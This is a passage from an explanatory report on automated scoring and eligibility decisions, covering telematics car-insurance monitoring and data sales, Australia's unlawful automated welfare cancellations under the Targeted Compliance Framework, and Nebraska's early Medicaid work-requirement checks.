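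The result is therefore a good reason to worry about the incentive to collect data, but it does not show that a sharing rule would have hurt this insurer's customers. The model also leaves out the possibility that competitors would start their own monitoring programmes. Jin and Vasserman suggest a compromise similar to a patent, in which the insurer keeps the data to itself for a short time and then has to share them.

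### When is hard braking a sign of bad driving?

Drivers who follow too closely or look at their phones often have to brake hard, but a careful driver also has to when a child runs into the road. Progressive acknowledges on its website that its technology cannot recognise defensive driving, such as braking suddenly to avoid an animal.

Over several months, though, one emergency barely changes an average score. Experienced drivers in Soleymanian and colleagues' data braked hard 4.4 times a day in their first week. At that rate, they would brake hard more than 600 times in 150 days, and few of those could be narrow escapes from a crash. By the appendix's equation, one extra hard brake in that time would lower the average score by about 0.03 points.

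Where someone drives matters more. In the first week, urban customers braked hard about once every 4.7 miles and rural customers once every 8 miles. Traffic lights, pedestrians and other drivers probably explain much of the difference. City driving may lead to more claims, in which case urban customers' lower scores reflect a real risk. But they already paid about 16% more in premiums, so the insurer might charge them twice for the same traffic unless it adjusts the score for this.

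After adjustment for age, sex and other factors, rural drivers at this insurer began with scores about two points higher, which changed the discount by only about 0.4% of the premium. The effect could be larger at an insurer that offers discounts of up to 40% or gives more weight to braking.

A penalty for hard braking can also change what a driver does in an emergency. Consumers' Checkbook cites a warning from the testing organisation Consumer Reports that drivers might roll through stop signs to protect their scores. Jin and Vasserman's results are somewhat reassuring, because liability claims fell during monitoring even though the insurer they studied penalised harsh braking and alerted drivers to it. Any dangerous reluctance to brake therefore did not outweigh the benefits, but the data cannot show whether some individual crashes were caused by a driver braking too late.

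### What do night-driving penalties do to shift workers?

Driving at night is riskier per mile because of darkness, tiredness and drunk drivers, so an insurer that wants accurate prices has a reason to take it into account. The programme that Jin and Vasserman studied penalised night driving as well as high mileage, speeding and harsh braking.

The penalty for late-night driving works as an incentive only for people who can choose when to drive. Someone who goes out late for pleasure can take a taxi or leave earlier, but a nurse whose shift ends at 2 a.m. cannot drive home in the afternoon instead. The nurse could brake gently and keep to the speed limit and still lose points every working day. The penalty would then raise the nurse's premium without making anyone safer, unless it pushed the nurse to change jobs.

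If an insurer deducted as many points for a late-night journey as Soleymanian and colleagues estimate for a hard brake, a worker who drives home late five days a week would lose an average of 2.7 points. At that insurer's rates, this would cost the worker about 0.5% of the premium. This is a small amount, but most programmes do not publish their weights, so shift workers cannot find out in advance whether they would lose a similar amount.

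The charge's accuracy depends on how risky shift workers are compared with other people on the road at the same hour. Many will be sober and know the route well, though some will be exhausted. If they make fewer claims than other night drivers, a single penalty for everyone overcharges them. Jin and Vasserman do not report results for shift workers, but an insurer could compare claims among customers who drive at similar hours for different reasons.

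### Driving data taken without clear consent

The customers in both studies had agreed to monitoring in return for a possible discount. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused General Motors (GM) of collecting and selling similar data without properly telling drivers. GM encouraged buyers to sign up for OnStar, its emergency and navigation service, and for a feature called Smart Driver, which it often presented as a way to assess their own driving.

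According to the FTC's complaint, the enrolment process for GM's Smart Driver programme was so confusing that some people did not know they had joined. GM recorded some drivers' locations as often as every three seconds. It sold data on hard braking, speeding and late-night driving to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices and refuse cover. One customer complained to GM that it was making them pay more for insurance.

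In *Every day, data collectors learn more about us than we suspect*, Ross retells a case that The New York Times reported in March 2024. Ken Dahl, a Chevrolet driver in Seattle who had never been responsible for an accident, saw his insurance premium rise 21%. He then discovered that the data broker LexisNexis held a 258-page report on his driving habits.

Entrepreneur's *Your Car Might Be a Snitch* gives a similar account involving another carmaker. Philip Siefke braked hard in his Toyota, and the insurer Progressive knew about it within a day. Six months after he bought the policy, his monthly premium had risen from under $300 to over $400. The timing does not prove that the hard braking caused the increase, and Siefke had no obvious way to find out whether it did.

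The FTC's order against GM, finalised in January 2026, bans GM from giving drivers' location and behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' explicit consent before collecting or sharing data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. GM told Insurance Journal that it had discontinued Smart Driver in 2024 (*GM to pay $12.75 Million to Settle California Driver Privacy Probe*, 2026).

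California announced its own $12.75 million settlement with GM in May 2026, subject to court approval. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), GM made about $20 million nationwide from selling data to the brokers LexisNexis and Verisk. Investigators found that the sales had not raised premiums in California, probably because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. Texas and Arkansas were still suing GM that month, according to White & Case's *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors*.

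The FTC's complaint covers millions of vehicles, so GM's reported revenue comes to no more than about $10 per vehicle. In Jin and Vasserman's model, the average customer would need to expect a gain of $93 to accept monitoring. The figures come from different groups of drivers, and the $93 includes compensation for the effort of driving carefully, but the comparison suggests that many GM owners would have refused if GM had asked them clearly and offered a share of the proceeds.

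Secret monitoring also loses the safer driving that produced 64% of the benefit Jin and Vasserman found, because people cannot drive more carefully to earn a discount if they don't know they are being scored. The insurer may still learn who is risky.

Texas made related allegations against the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity in January 2025. The state says Arity paid developers to include its tracking software in their phone apps, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Texas AG Ken Paxton sues Allstate over collection of driver data*. It also alleges that the companies gathered location data on more than 45 million people, and that insurers used the data to justify raising premiums or denying cover, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025). Allstate replied that Arity acts only after consumers consent "in a simple and transparent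 way".

If Texas is right about how the data were gathered, they raise concerns about accuracy as well as consent. A phone moves in much the same way whether its owner is driving or sitting in the back of a taxi. Unless the software can distinguish the two, an insurer could charge someone more because of another person's driving.

So far, the courts have mainly considered where Texas can sue. Texas sued six companies, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas AG Ken Paxton Takes Action Against Allstate*. In April 2025 a judge dismissed two of them, the parent company Allstate Corporation and Arity 875, because neither was headquartered or incorporated in the state, according to MLex's *Texas court lacks jurisdiction over Allstate, subsidiary, judge says* (2025). An appeals court heard arguments about jurisdiction on 21 May 2026 and seemed divided, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense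 to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026). The jurisdiction dispute does not settle whether the companies did what Texas alleges.

### When the monitored policy is the only affordable one

Clear consent means less when a driver has no affordable alternative. A 19-year-old who can spend $2,000 a year on insurance might be offered an ordinary policy for $3,000 or a monitored one for $1,800. Even if the insurer calls the $1,200 difference a voluntary discount, this driver must accept monitoring or stop driving, since every state in Jin and Vasserman's study requires liability insurance. A 15% surcharge at renewal would raise the monitored policy's price to $2,070, more than the driver can spend. Monitoring would then affect whether the driver can get insurance as well as what it costs, and that may be coercive if the driver needs the car to get to work.

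Competition protects most drivers from this kind of pressure. In Jin and Vasserman's model, an insurer could push all its customers into monitoring with a large enough surcharge for refusing, but too many would leave for other companies. The most profitable surcharge was only 2.7%. A new driver who gets few affordable offers has less of this protection, and a market-wide average is a poor guide to what an insurer could charge them.

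Young drivers also have the most to gain from monitoring. They have had little time to build a record, so an insurer must otherwise judge them largely by how other young people drive. Jin and Vasserman found especially large hidden differences in risk among new customers with no past claims, so an insurer can learn more from their driving scores than from an experienced driver's. With a good score, a careful 19-year-old could get a lower price than one based on other young drivers' crashes.

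In Soleymanian and colleagues' data, the youngest of four age groups raised their driving scores by 8.6 points over 26 weeks, while the oldest raised theirs by less than one point. It is less clear that young drivers' crash risk fell more than older drivers' did, because Jin and Vasserman found no systematic differences in how much claims fell across different kinds of customer.

If the same 19-year-old worked nights in a city warehouse, late journeys and heavy traffic would lower their score however carefully they drove, and they could not afford to lose the discount. Neither study followed drivers who lost an affordable policy because of their scores, so neither can show how many of them gave up driving, lost a job or drove without insurance.

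## What happened when Australia automated penalties for job seekers?

Since July 2018, Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework has made unemployment benefit and several similar payments depend on tasks such as applying for jobs. Job seekers with too many recorded failures can lose the income they live on. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies, has investigated the framework twice. When the Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) appeared, the main benefit paid at most A$837 a fortnight, except in special cases, and researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978.

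Three kinds of organisation run the framework. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy. Contractors known as employment service providers help people find work, but also set their tasks and record their failures. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits under the name Centrelink, decides on financial penalties. The software that connects them applies fixed rules and does not learn from data.

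### How a job seeker loses a payment

A job seeker agrees to a plan of tasks, which may include a minimum number of job applications, appointments with the provider and job interviews. If the person misses a task, the provider decides whether they had a valid reason, such as illness, domestic violence or a lack of safe housing. If they did not, they get a demerit. Demerits, the framework's compliance metric, move people from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone and then towards the Penalty Zone.

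| Step | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| First missed task | Provider | A demerit and a move to the Warning Zone |
| Third demerit | Provider, in a "capability interview" | Return to the Green Zone if the person cannot manage the tasks |
| Fifth demerit in six months | Services Australia, in a "capability assessment" | Return to the Green Zone, or entry to the Penalty Zone |
| First failure in the Penalty Zone | Services Australia | Loss of one week's payment |
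| Second failure | Services Australia | Loss of two weeks' payment |
| Third failure | Services Australia | Cancellation, a four-week wait and a new application |

People leave the Warning Zone after six months of meeting every requirement, and the Penalty Zone after three. Missing a job interview can bring the next capability check forward.

The software can also suspend a payment until the person makes contact or gives a valid reason. In the Green and Warning Zones, people have five business days to do so before the suspension starts, but in the Penalty Zone it starts immediately. A Services Australia officer then considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer records a third failure without one, the software cancels the payment.

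Suspensions are far more common than penalties. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 people in 2023–24. Of those people, 6,895 (fewer than 1%) also received a financial penalty. A suspended payment is paid in full once the person reconnects, but their rent may be due before then.

People can appeal only some of these steps. Services Australia does not review demerits; it sends people who dispute them back to the provider or DEWR. Nobody can appeal the result of a capability assessment. A job seeker can challenge a cancellation at a tribunal, but the only reason given in the template letter that the Ombudsman examined was the lack of a reasonable excuse.

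### A discretion that officials never used

Before April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel a payment once a person had persistently failed to meet requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament changed the wording from "must" to "may", after which officials also had to decide whether the penalty was appropriate in that person's circumstances. The government gave the example of someone who missed a morning appointment but attended later the same day.

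Neither agency changed its procedures or its software. Officers still asked only about the excuse, and the software still cancelled payments as soon as they recorded their answer. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, it made 985 cancellations affecting 964 people. The Ombudsman found that all 985 cancellations were unlawful. The process included human judgment, because an officer had investigated each person's excuse, but no officer then asked the question that the new law required.

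DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had meant the amendment to reflect existing practice, so it had planned no changes. Its policy staff assumed that the department's lawyers knew the software cancelled payments automatically. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording implied, and later said they had never designed the wording to support automated decisions. Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean, and called a meeting about it "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that nobody had identified any effect on Services Australia, and the agency raised no further concerns.

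Routine testing was unlikely to catch the mistake. DEWR tested the software against its business rules, the detailed instructions that programmers turn into code. If the rules omit a legal discretion, software that follows them will pass the test and still break the law. Services Australia's quality checks had a similar weakness, because staff assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman accepted that the right course was unclear in September but concluded that DEWR knew enough to act by March. By waiting, it had left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

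Some people whose payments were cancelled unlawfully might still have lost them if an official had used the discretion. When DEWR later reviewed the cases, it chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payments under a lawful decision, according to the Ombudsman. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, or 68%. The reviewers worked from old and incomplete records, but by the department's own test, most of these people should not have lost the money.

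### Who lost their payments

First Nations people (Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians) made up 46% of the people whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled, but 16% of the people using provider-run services over roughly the same period. These shares imply that a First Nations job seeker was about four and a half times as likely as another job seeker to lose a payment this way.

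Officers' failure to use the discretion cannot by itself explain this gap, because it affected everyone. The gap could have arisen earlier, when providers set tasks and recorded demerits, or when Services Australia assessed what people could manage. In the cases the Ombudsman reviewed, assessment outcomes depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves and whether they would describe their problems to an officer they had never met. That would put anyone facing a language or cultural barrier at a disadvantage.

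About a quarter of the 964 people had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an independent review that DEWR commissioned, explains that such a record could lead to easier requirements but did not limit the action that followed when a person missed one.

### How often officials reversed providers' decisions

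Services Australia investigated 18,170 reported failures in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024. It rejected 27% of them, or about 4,900, after talking to the job seeker. According to the Ombudsman, 21% of the rejections were for medical conditions and another 21% for confusion about the requirement, such as going to the wrong place. Only 7% involved no failure at all, for instance because the person had attended on time or the provider had not notified them properly. So in most of the rejected cases, the provider may have been right that the person missed something but wrong to treat it as inexcusable.

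DEWR also reviewed failures recorded against people at earlier stages. It removed 19% of the failures for people heading towards the Penalty Zone and 17% of the failures that had put people in it.

In discussing reversals, the Ombudsman also reported that 51% of the 3,820 people whom Services Australia assessed between July and September 2024 could not meet the requirements in their plans. Services Australia rightly objected that these assessments test whether a person can manage the plan and do not overturn a provider's decision. Still, about half of the people one step from the Penalty Zone had been collecting demerits under plans that did not suit them. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was newly disclosed information, which the person might not have told the provider or the provider might not have recorded.

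These percentages come from cases that had reached an official or a departmental check, so they don't give the error rate for all 1.37 million suspensions in a year. Providers may have judged simpler cases more accurately, or less carefully.

DEWR had reason to watch providers closely but took little formal action against them. Between July 2022 and July 2024, it issued 11 warning notices and put one provider on an improvement plan. It also sent 29 providers a total of 85 requests to explain inappropriate use of the framework, all in the last three months of that period. DEWR first told the Ombudsman that it had built an app to flag suspicious patterns, such as a sudden rise in demerits, but later said the app was unfinished.

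### Suspended first and heard later

The Ombudsman also found the immediate suspensions in the Penalty Zone unfair. People had to argue their case while they had no income, and some might not have received the notice. The 27% rejection rate strengthens this objection, because it suggests the software suspended thousands of payments to people whose excuses an officer later accepted.

The Ombudsman recommended giving people in the Penalty Zone the same five days' grace as everyone else. Services Australia did not accept the recommendation, saying the decision belonged to DEWR. The five days would let people with a good excuse explain themselves before they missed a payment. An immediate suspension may prompt a faster reply than a warning, but the grace period would delay that pressure only briefly.

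### Faults in the software

The 985 cancellations happened because nobody updated the system to reflect a change in the law. In other cases, the software did not apply the rules correctly. Two faults kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, exposing 1,165 people to penalties they should not have faced. DEWR's IT staff identified the first fault in April 2020, but the department did not release a fix until August 2023. The repairs then created another fault, which wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 people. A further fault, present since 2018, put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before their capability assessments were complete.

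Deloitte traced these problems to the way the framework's designers had translated law and policy into code. The documents it received listed more than 370 business rules but did not consistently connect each rule to the law or policy behind it. Some rules determined whether a person had complied and others only kept the software running, but the documents mixed the two. Programmers had added hurried fixes over the years, and nobody had a complete description of how the system worked. Staff had to work backwards from the code and the records to find out why the system had penalised somebody.

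DEWR could not be sure of stopping the software. On 24 September 2024 it ordered a halt to one type of cancellation, but the software cancelled another 45 people's payments between October and December.

Deloitte nevertheless argued against suspending the whole framework. It counted 1,326 people harmed by known faults over five years, in a system that handles more than 640,000 cases at a time, and put the detected error rate below 0.01%. Because 1,326 is about 0.2% of 640,000, Deloitte must have counted the same people in the caseload repeatedly over the five years, which partly explains the low rate. Most of the people in that caseload were never in the Penalty Zone, where these faults caused harm. The rate also leaves out the 964 unlawful cancellations and any undiscovered faults, and Deloitte concluded that the system's poor documentation made faults hard to find.

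Deloitte reissued its report in September 2025 to correct faulty citations and an inaccurate summary of a court case, and said its findings had not changed. The Ombudsman's separate investigation supports the main finding, that DEWR could not show its software followed the law.

### The protections that Parliament ordered

The 2022 law that created the discretion also required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework. The framework was to set binding rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility for the use of technology in employment services. DEWR drafted one in 2022 and 2023 but delayed issuing it after the royal commission on Robodebt, so that it would match a planned government-wide policy on automated decisions.

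Robodebt was an earlier Australian scheme in which software raised debts against welfare recipients, often wrongly, by assuming they had earned their annual income evenly across the year. The royal commission reported in July 2023 that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

The Ombudsman rejected DEWR's reason for the delay because the department could have issued the protections and revised them later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026. As of its latest update, it was still considering the responses.

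### What DEWR paused and what it has resumed

DEWR stopped the penalties in stages. In July 2024 it paused cancellations for a third failure in the Penalty Zone, and in September it paused cancellations for failing to reconnect. In March 2025 it paused the one-week and two-week penalties, along with penalties for people who lose a job through their own conduct. Ordinary suspensions for missed tasks continued.

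On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed two parts of the framework. It can again suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work, and cancel the payments of people who do not reconnect within four weeks of being told how to. The remaining penalties should return in early 2027. Shepparton News reported that Simon Duggan, the head of DEWR, told a Senate committee that these penalties will take longer because they are harder to make lawful.

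A person can have their payment cancelled for failing to reconnect without ever reaching the Penalty Zone. According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*, someone who misses a task has five business days to respond before their payment is suspended. After the suspension, DEWR notifies them of what they must do to reconnect, and they then have four weeks to do it or give a valid reason for not doing it. If they do neither, their payment may be cancelled, so even a person with a valid reason can lose the payment by not giving that reason in time.

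The software had been counting those four weeks from the wrong date since December 2020. It started the count when it notified people of the original failure instead of when it told them how to reconnect, so people had two fewer days. DEWR says it has corrected the dates and rewritten the notices to explain what people must do and by when, and how to seek a review.

Cancellations under the reconnection rule affect many more people than the kind that first drew the Ombudsman's attention. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, a joint statement with four other welfare, legal and disability groups, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) says the rule ended more than 80,000 payments in one year before the pause. By comparison, the 985 unlawful cancellations for repeated failures amount to about 440 a year. Some of the people cut off under the reconnection rule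 had probably found work and stopped replying, but the total does not show how many.

### Who gets compensation

By December 2025, 604 of the 964 people had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445. That is close to four weeks of the lowest rate of the main benefit, so the payments did little more than return the money people had lost. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim, and nobody had done so.

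DEWR found enough evidence in its own files to recommend compensation for 603 people. It asked the other 361 for more information, but only 54 replied, and it recommended compensation for 37 of them. People with strong claims were probably more likely to reply, but a success rate of 69% suggests that some of the 307 who didn't reply would also have qualified. The Ombudsman called the process unfair because it made job seekers find old evidence to correct the agencies' mistake. In its first letter, DEWR did not tell people when it had cancelled their payments.

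A larger round of compensation began in October 2026 for people who lost payments under the reconnection rule. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) reports that the government has invited more than 50,000 people to apply. Economic Justice Australia, a group of community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally.

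The two figures probably differ because DEWR is inviting the people most likely to qualify for compensation, while the higher estimate counts illegal cancellations whether or not they caused a loss. The two-day error took a payment from anyone who would have reconnected on the last day, but it may have made no difference to people who had already moved into a job. People can apply without an invitation.

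### The arguments over resuming

In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026), Duggan mainly argues that DEWR must administer the law Parliament has passed, and adds that the work helps connect people with jobs and protects the integrity of employment services. Duggan promised to restart each penalty only when satisfied that its software and procedures were lawful. For the penalties still on hold, that includes making sure a person takes part in key decisions and uses discretion where the law requires it.

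The first of these arguments has some merit. Officials cannot suspend a law indefinitely because they dislike it or find it hard to apply, and DEWR has fixed the error that led it to pause the reconnection rule. But officials must also apply the law correctly, and the welfare groups say DEWR has not shown that it can. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department pointed to "necessary IT changes" and better training. This response addresses the known date error but gives outsiders no way to check for others.

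The groups want the government to abolish the whole framework, including suspensions. Cassandra Goldie of the Australian Council of Social Service argues that cancellations leave people unable to buy food and do nothing to help them find work. Separate evidence is needed to show whether penalties raise employment, but even if they did, the loss of money for food and rent would count against them. The Antipoverty Centre says a government senator acknowledged in October 2025 that suspensions cause harm but defended keeping them.

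Human involvement is also disputed. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, says the resumed rules allow cancellation without human oversight. Duggan mentioned better guidance for decision-makers under these rules, which suggests that people have some role. But the promise of "enhanced human decision making" covers only the penalties that remain paused. DEWR's description of the reconnection process also includes no step requiring an official to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling.

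The reconnection rule also works fairly only if people can reach someone in time. The Antipoverty Centre and its partners say that callers to DEWR's customer service line routinely wait more than three hours for help with unfair penalties. Clearer notices will not help a job seeker whose phone credit runs out before anyone answers.

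## Why are people who meet a condition recorded as failing it?

When Australian officials rejected a provider's report of a failure, the job seeker had usually missed something but had a good excuse. Under a new work rule in Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, even someone who works every day could lose coverage because the state has no proof of their work. In India's rural jobs programme, a worker can turn up but not have the day's attendance recorded because an app doesn't recognise their face.

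### The 80-hour rule in Medicaid

Under a 2025 federal law, many adults on Medicaid must work or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, or study at least half-time. According to MPR News' *U.S. gives states 6 more months to remove people from Medicaid* (2026), the rule applies to people who joined through an optional expansion that 40 states adopted, mainly to cover poorer adults without children at home. Mulvihill (2026), in *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements*, puts their number at nearly 20 million. People are exempt if they are over 64, care for a child under 14 or are too medically frail to work.

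States must check each person at least every six months, Niasse (2026) reports in *US agency announces interim guidance on Medicaid work requirements*. If a state cannot confirm that someone complies, it must send a notice and allow 30 days for a reply, according to The Washington Times (2026).

A person can also pass on income alone by earning $580 a month, which is what 80 hours would pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Someone who earns $20 an hour reaches that amount in 29 hours, but someone who volunteers for 80 hours and earns nothing cannot pass this way.

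Arkansas enforced a Medicaid work rule in 2018, and thousands of people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped it the following year. Since 2023, Georgia has offered Medicaid to a limited group of adults who meet an 80-hour condition. Opponents of the new law cite research in which earlier work requirements did not lead more people to find jobs, according to Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026).

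### Nebraska's first four months

Nebraska began applying the rule before the national start date of January 2027. The rule has covered new applicants since 1 May 2026 and existing members whose coverage came up for renewal from the end of July. About 70,000 people in the state are subject to it.

Nebraska published its first figures in September. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) counts at least 1,090 people who lost coverage or could not get it. *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements*, a guide from the advocacy group Nebraska Appleseed, divides them into 533 existing members and 557 applicants.

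| May to August 2026 | Existing members | New applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or refused coverage under the rule | 533 | 557 |
| Because information was missing | 490 (92%) | about 470 (84%) |
| Because they did not meet the rule | 43 (8%) | about 90 (16%) |

Nearly nine in ten of these were procedural losses. The figures don't show whether the cause was red tape, as the Georgetown analysis concludes, or people not working. Someone with no job and no exemption has little reason to return a form saying so, and would also be listed under missing information. That makes 43 a poor count of the members who really fell short and 490 an equally poor count of wrongful exclusions. Mulvihill notes that nobody knows how many of those who sent nothing were complying.

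The uncertainty is large. Nebraska's health department says 93% of existing members kept their coverage, so about 70 in every 1,000 lost it. Two different hypothetical groups of 1,000 people could both produce that result.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the rule or are exempt | 990 | 940 |
| State confirms from its own records | 840 | 840 |
| State asks for proof | 160 | 160 |
| Send good proof | 90 | 90 |
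| Lose coverage | 70 | 70 |
| Lose coverage despite complying or being exempt | 60 | 10 |

The state would see only the middle four rows, which are the same for both groups. In group A, six out of seven people who lose coverage should have kept it, while in group B only one in seven should have. The state could not distinguish the groups by collecting more of the same administrative data. Someone would have to contact a sample of the people who did not reply and find out what they had been doing.

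The count of applicants is also incomplete. Another 4,434 could not enrol for what the state called "any other reason", and the Georgetown analysis raises the possibility that some of them failed on paperwork. Many may have earned too much to qualify, but if one in ten had been unable to document work or an exemption, the total would rise from 1,090 to more than 1,500.

A state spokesperson called the launch "very successful" and said that 86% of affected applicants met the rule or qualified for an exclusion, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). If the 557 refused applicants are the other 14%, the state based that percentage on about 4,000 people and left out the 4,434 unexplained cases, which are a larger group.

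Morgan Henderson, an economist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, found that about 25% fewer people than expected had newly enrolled in Nebraska, even after allowing for an existing downward trend. Applications had not fallen as much. Henderson suspects that slower processing explains part of the gap, because staff have more to check and the state did not hire anyone to help. An applicant whose file is still waiting has no coverage but is not counted as refused. The counts Mulvihill reported at the end of November ran only to August.

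### Why applicants face a harder test

In Nebraska, an applicant must have done 80 hours of a qualifying activity in the month before applying. A member needs only one such month since the last renewal, which was usually a year earlier.

Suppose a cook works full-time until the end of March, loses the job and applies for Medicaid in May. The state checks April, finds no work and refuses the application. A colleague with the same work history who was already enrolled could renew in July by showing work in March, or in any other month of the past year. The cook did fail the condition, so the refusal is not a wrongful exclusion, but people often apply for Medicaid because they have just lost a job and the insurance that came with it.

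The members' advantage will shrink in 2027, when renewals move to every six months and the state has fewer months to look at. Other states plan to be stricter from the start. Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana and New Hampshire told KFF, a health policy research organisation, in a survey that they would look back over longer periods than the law requires. Indiana and New Hampshire also plan to check compliance every quarter, which makes it more likely that an eligible person will miss a letter.

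### How automatic data checks work

An automatic data check confirms compliance from records the agency already holds. In Nebraska, the state looks for wages in payroll and other databases. If it finds at least $580 in a month that counts, the member passes and need not send anything. If it finds neither enough income nor an exemption, it asks the member for information. The check needs only matched records and a fixed cut-off, not a learned model.

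CMS, the federal agency in charge, wants states to rely on such checks. Dan Brillman, who runs its Medicaid centre, said people should not have to track down paperwork if a state's data already show that they work or qualify for an exclusion, according to Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026). CMS (2026) also described $200 million in grants for state systems and administration, and more than $600 million in support promised by technology vendors.

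Database checks seem to spare many people from having to send proof. Nebraska told its advisory committee that it had confirmed most members this way. Of the 2,449 members who renewed because of a qualifying activity, 97% qualified by meeting the $580 income test. Income is the easiest thing for the state to look up, but the state has not published how many of those members it confirmed without asking for payslips.

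The 97% figure covers only people who passed, so it can't be used to work out what share of working people the check finds. The remaining 3%, only about 70 of the 2,449, qualified in some other way, such as by studying, volunteering or documenting their hours. Perhaps few members do these things, or perhaps those who do have trouble proving it.

Wage databases work best for people with an ordinary employer. AJMC (2026) warns that independent contractors and small-business employees can lose insurance over paperwork. A cleaner with six private clients may work 30 hours a week and have no payroll record. Someone who has just started a job may have worked enough hours before any wages reach a database. Both would have to supply their own evidence, and the cleaner would have to do so at every renewal.

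### Exemptions are harder to find than wages

Exemptions kept more Nebraska members covered than work did. Of the members who kept their coverage, 61% were exempt, mostly as parents or as medically frail people. A state's files may show that a member has a young child, but illness is harder to establish.

KFF Health News' *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* reports that states were ready to draw up lists of conditions that would exempt people, and that searching their data for proof of illness was already difficult. This is a particular problem for new applicants, who may have few past medical claims for the state to search, as LeadingAge's *CMS Issues IFC on Medicaid Work Requirements* explains. People who have been too poor to see a doctor have little medical record of their illness.

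One remedy is to accept people's own statements that they meet the condition. CMS allows people to declare their own medical frailty in 2027, but after that only once per enrolment period, according to LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people. The limit should deter false claims, but someone with a lasting illness may later need documents to prove they still have it.

The definition of frailty is in dispute. In October 2026 a federal court in Boston found CMS's definition too strict and barred the agency from enforcing it. Two senior Democrats in Congress said that a cancer diagnosis might not have been enough to qualify under that definition, and that CMS planned to appeal. States therefore have to build a check for an exemption that the courts may redefine again.

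Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old in Omaha, told reporters that shortly after he learned he had kidney cancer, a hospital called to say he had lost his Medicaid coverage. He also had diabetes, a chronic lung disease and a long history of drug addiction. Nebraska's exemptions from its Medicaid work requirement include serious health conditions and substance use disorder. McCreary said a call-centre worker told him he had not met the requirement, and that he cancelled a scan as a result.

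It is uncertain, though, why McCreary lost his coverage. Salcedo (2026) reports in *Medicaid's work rule is due January 1* that the number he remembers calling belonged to an outsourced centre for food assistance accounts, and that the state has no record of his call. According to Nebraska Appleseed, his insurer said it would sort out the problem because he had since turned 65, but the lapse delayed his care by more than two months. If his account is right, the state could have found the exemption in his medical records before the hospital phoned him.

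Enrolment in food assistance can also supply the missing proof. People who are subject to and meet the work requirement in SNAP, the federal food programme, do not have to meet Medicaid's separately. KFF (2026) explains that a state with linked systems can confirm SNAP enrolment and avoid checking the same work twice.

Anyone who lost food assistance (SNAP) over paperwork may also have lost the record that would have confirmed their Medicaid coverage automatically. The 2025 law also tightened SNAP's work rule, and participation fell by 14%, from 41.7 million people in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials attributed to their difficulties putting the new rules into practice.

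Some people cannot find out whether the rule applies to them. Nebraska Appleseed describes a legally blind mother who considered having a medically necessary port removed while she was still insured, because a state employee had wrongly told her she would lose Medicaid when her youngest child turned 14. She and her lawyer needed more than an hour on the phone to establish that she belonged to a category of Medicaid with no work rule. Neither the state's website nor its letters showed which category she was in. Because she never lost coverage, she is not included in counts of people who lost it for procedural reasons.

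### Is Nebraska a fair preview?

Nebraska owns the software that determines eligibility, while most states depend on outside vendors for theirs. Drew Gonshorowski, the state's Medicaid director, told reporters that this let Nebraska be "more nimble" about verification, according to Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday*.

Nebraska was also fairly lenient about proof. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) calls the state an exception because it let people declare their own compliance. In a survey the report cites, 29 of 43 states planned to accept such declarations and nine were considering it, but CMS wanted states to require verification. If CMS prevails, a contractor who could just sign a statement in Nebraska in June might need invoices in other states.

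However, Nebraska started eight months early and hired no extra staff. *Nebraska's Rushed Implementation of Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*, by Families USA, criticised the state for being vague about its automatic checks and for enforcing the rule without first running the system for a while. A state that takes longer and answers its phones could do better, even with stricter rules on proof.

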